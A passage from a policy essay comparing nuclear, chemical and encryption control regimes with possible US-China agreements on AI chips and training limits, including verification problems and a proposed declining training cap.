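| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Yes, of new nuclear powers | Only its exports | Inspectors check buyers | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Yes | Yes, at declared factories | Yes |
| Encryption | No | Only its exports | No | Yes |
| AI chips in 2026 | Partly | Only exports and some foreign use | Location partly, use hardly at all | Yes |

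A shared fear seems necessary for a shared rule, but the Baruch Plan shows that it isn't enough. The chemical weapons treaty shows that control is possible even with a mass market, though harder. These few cases were hand-picked, so they can suggest conditions for shared rules but can't prove them.

AI chips are easier to control than encryption because a foreign rival needs factories, machines and memory to make them. Trained models are much more like encryption because anyone can copy an open-weight model. Foreign developers also publish good ones, so export controls on models could well fail as the controls on encryption did. The failed offer on encryption keys is also a warning for chip tracking. Chinese officials have already accused Nvidia of putting back doors in the H20, and other foreign buyers could start to suspect the same.

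A slowdown on American terms would resemble the Baruch Plan, because China would have to open its data centres to inspection while it was behind. Limiting American training from the first day would remove part of China's reason to object, whereas the Baruch Plan only promised that the United States would disarm later.

Washington and Beijing could take a smaller first step, modeled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, by agreeing now that neither will supply large clusters to buyers who refuse to say who will use them. Huawei sells most of its AI chips at home, but it could become an important exporter, as the Soviet nuclear industry could in 1975. The agreement could help keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states, as Hendrycks and colleagues want, and the United States could join without first lifting its own controls on China. But the embargo would be a greater obstacle than it was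 in 1975, because the Soviet Union already had a full nuclear industry, while China still wants chips and machines that Washington is denying it. Other countries might also see the agreement as a cartel, as the French feared they would see the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Such an agreement would not slow AI development in either country. The chemical treaty is a better model for doing that, because it restricts an activity wherever it takes place. A scholar at Yale's China law centre, replying to Krige and Daniels in *Export Control as National Security Policy* (Issues in Science and Technology), objects that export controls on technology seek safety "not by restricting its harmful use but by restricting its users". This fairly describes the chip controls, which can treat the same training run differently depending on the customer's nationality.

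### Where the comparison fails

Chemical weapons had limited military value to countries with nuclear ones, so the superpowers lost little by giving them up. Governments expect AI to bring economic growth and military power, so they are much less likely to agree that they would be better off without the most capable systems.

Inspectors would also have a harder job. A chemical sample can reveal a nerve agent, and nuclear material gives off radiation, but today's chips keep no comparable trace of a forbidden training run.

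The chemical industry helped develop the treaty and supported it, partly because the treaty restricts trade with countries that stay out. An AI agreement might divide American companies. Nvidia could gain if membership reopened the Chinese market, while AI developers would face limits on their main product.

The older agreements also had more time. Seven years passed between the American signature of the chemical treaty and the first inspection. If training methods improve at the pace Scher and colleagues estimate, almost any fixed limit on training would become far too loose in that time. Negotiators would have to move much faster, and they could not let one member block every update, as Russia has done in Wassenaar. One solution would be a training limit that falls each year unless both governments agree to keep it unchanged.
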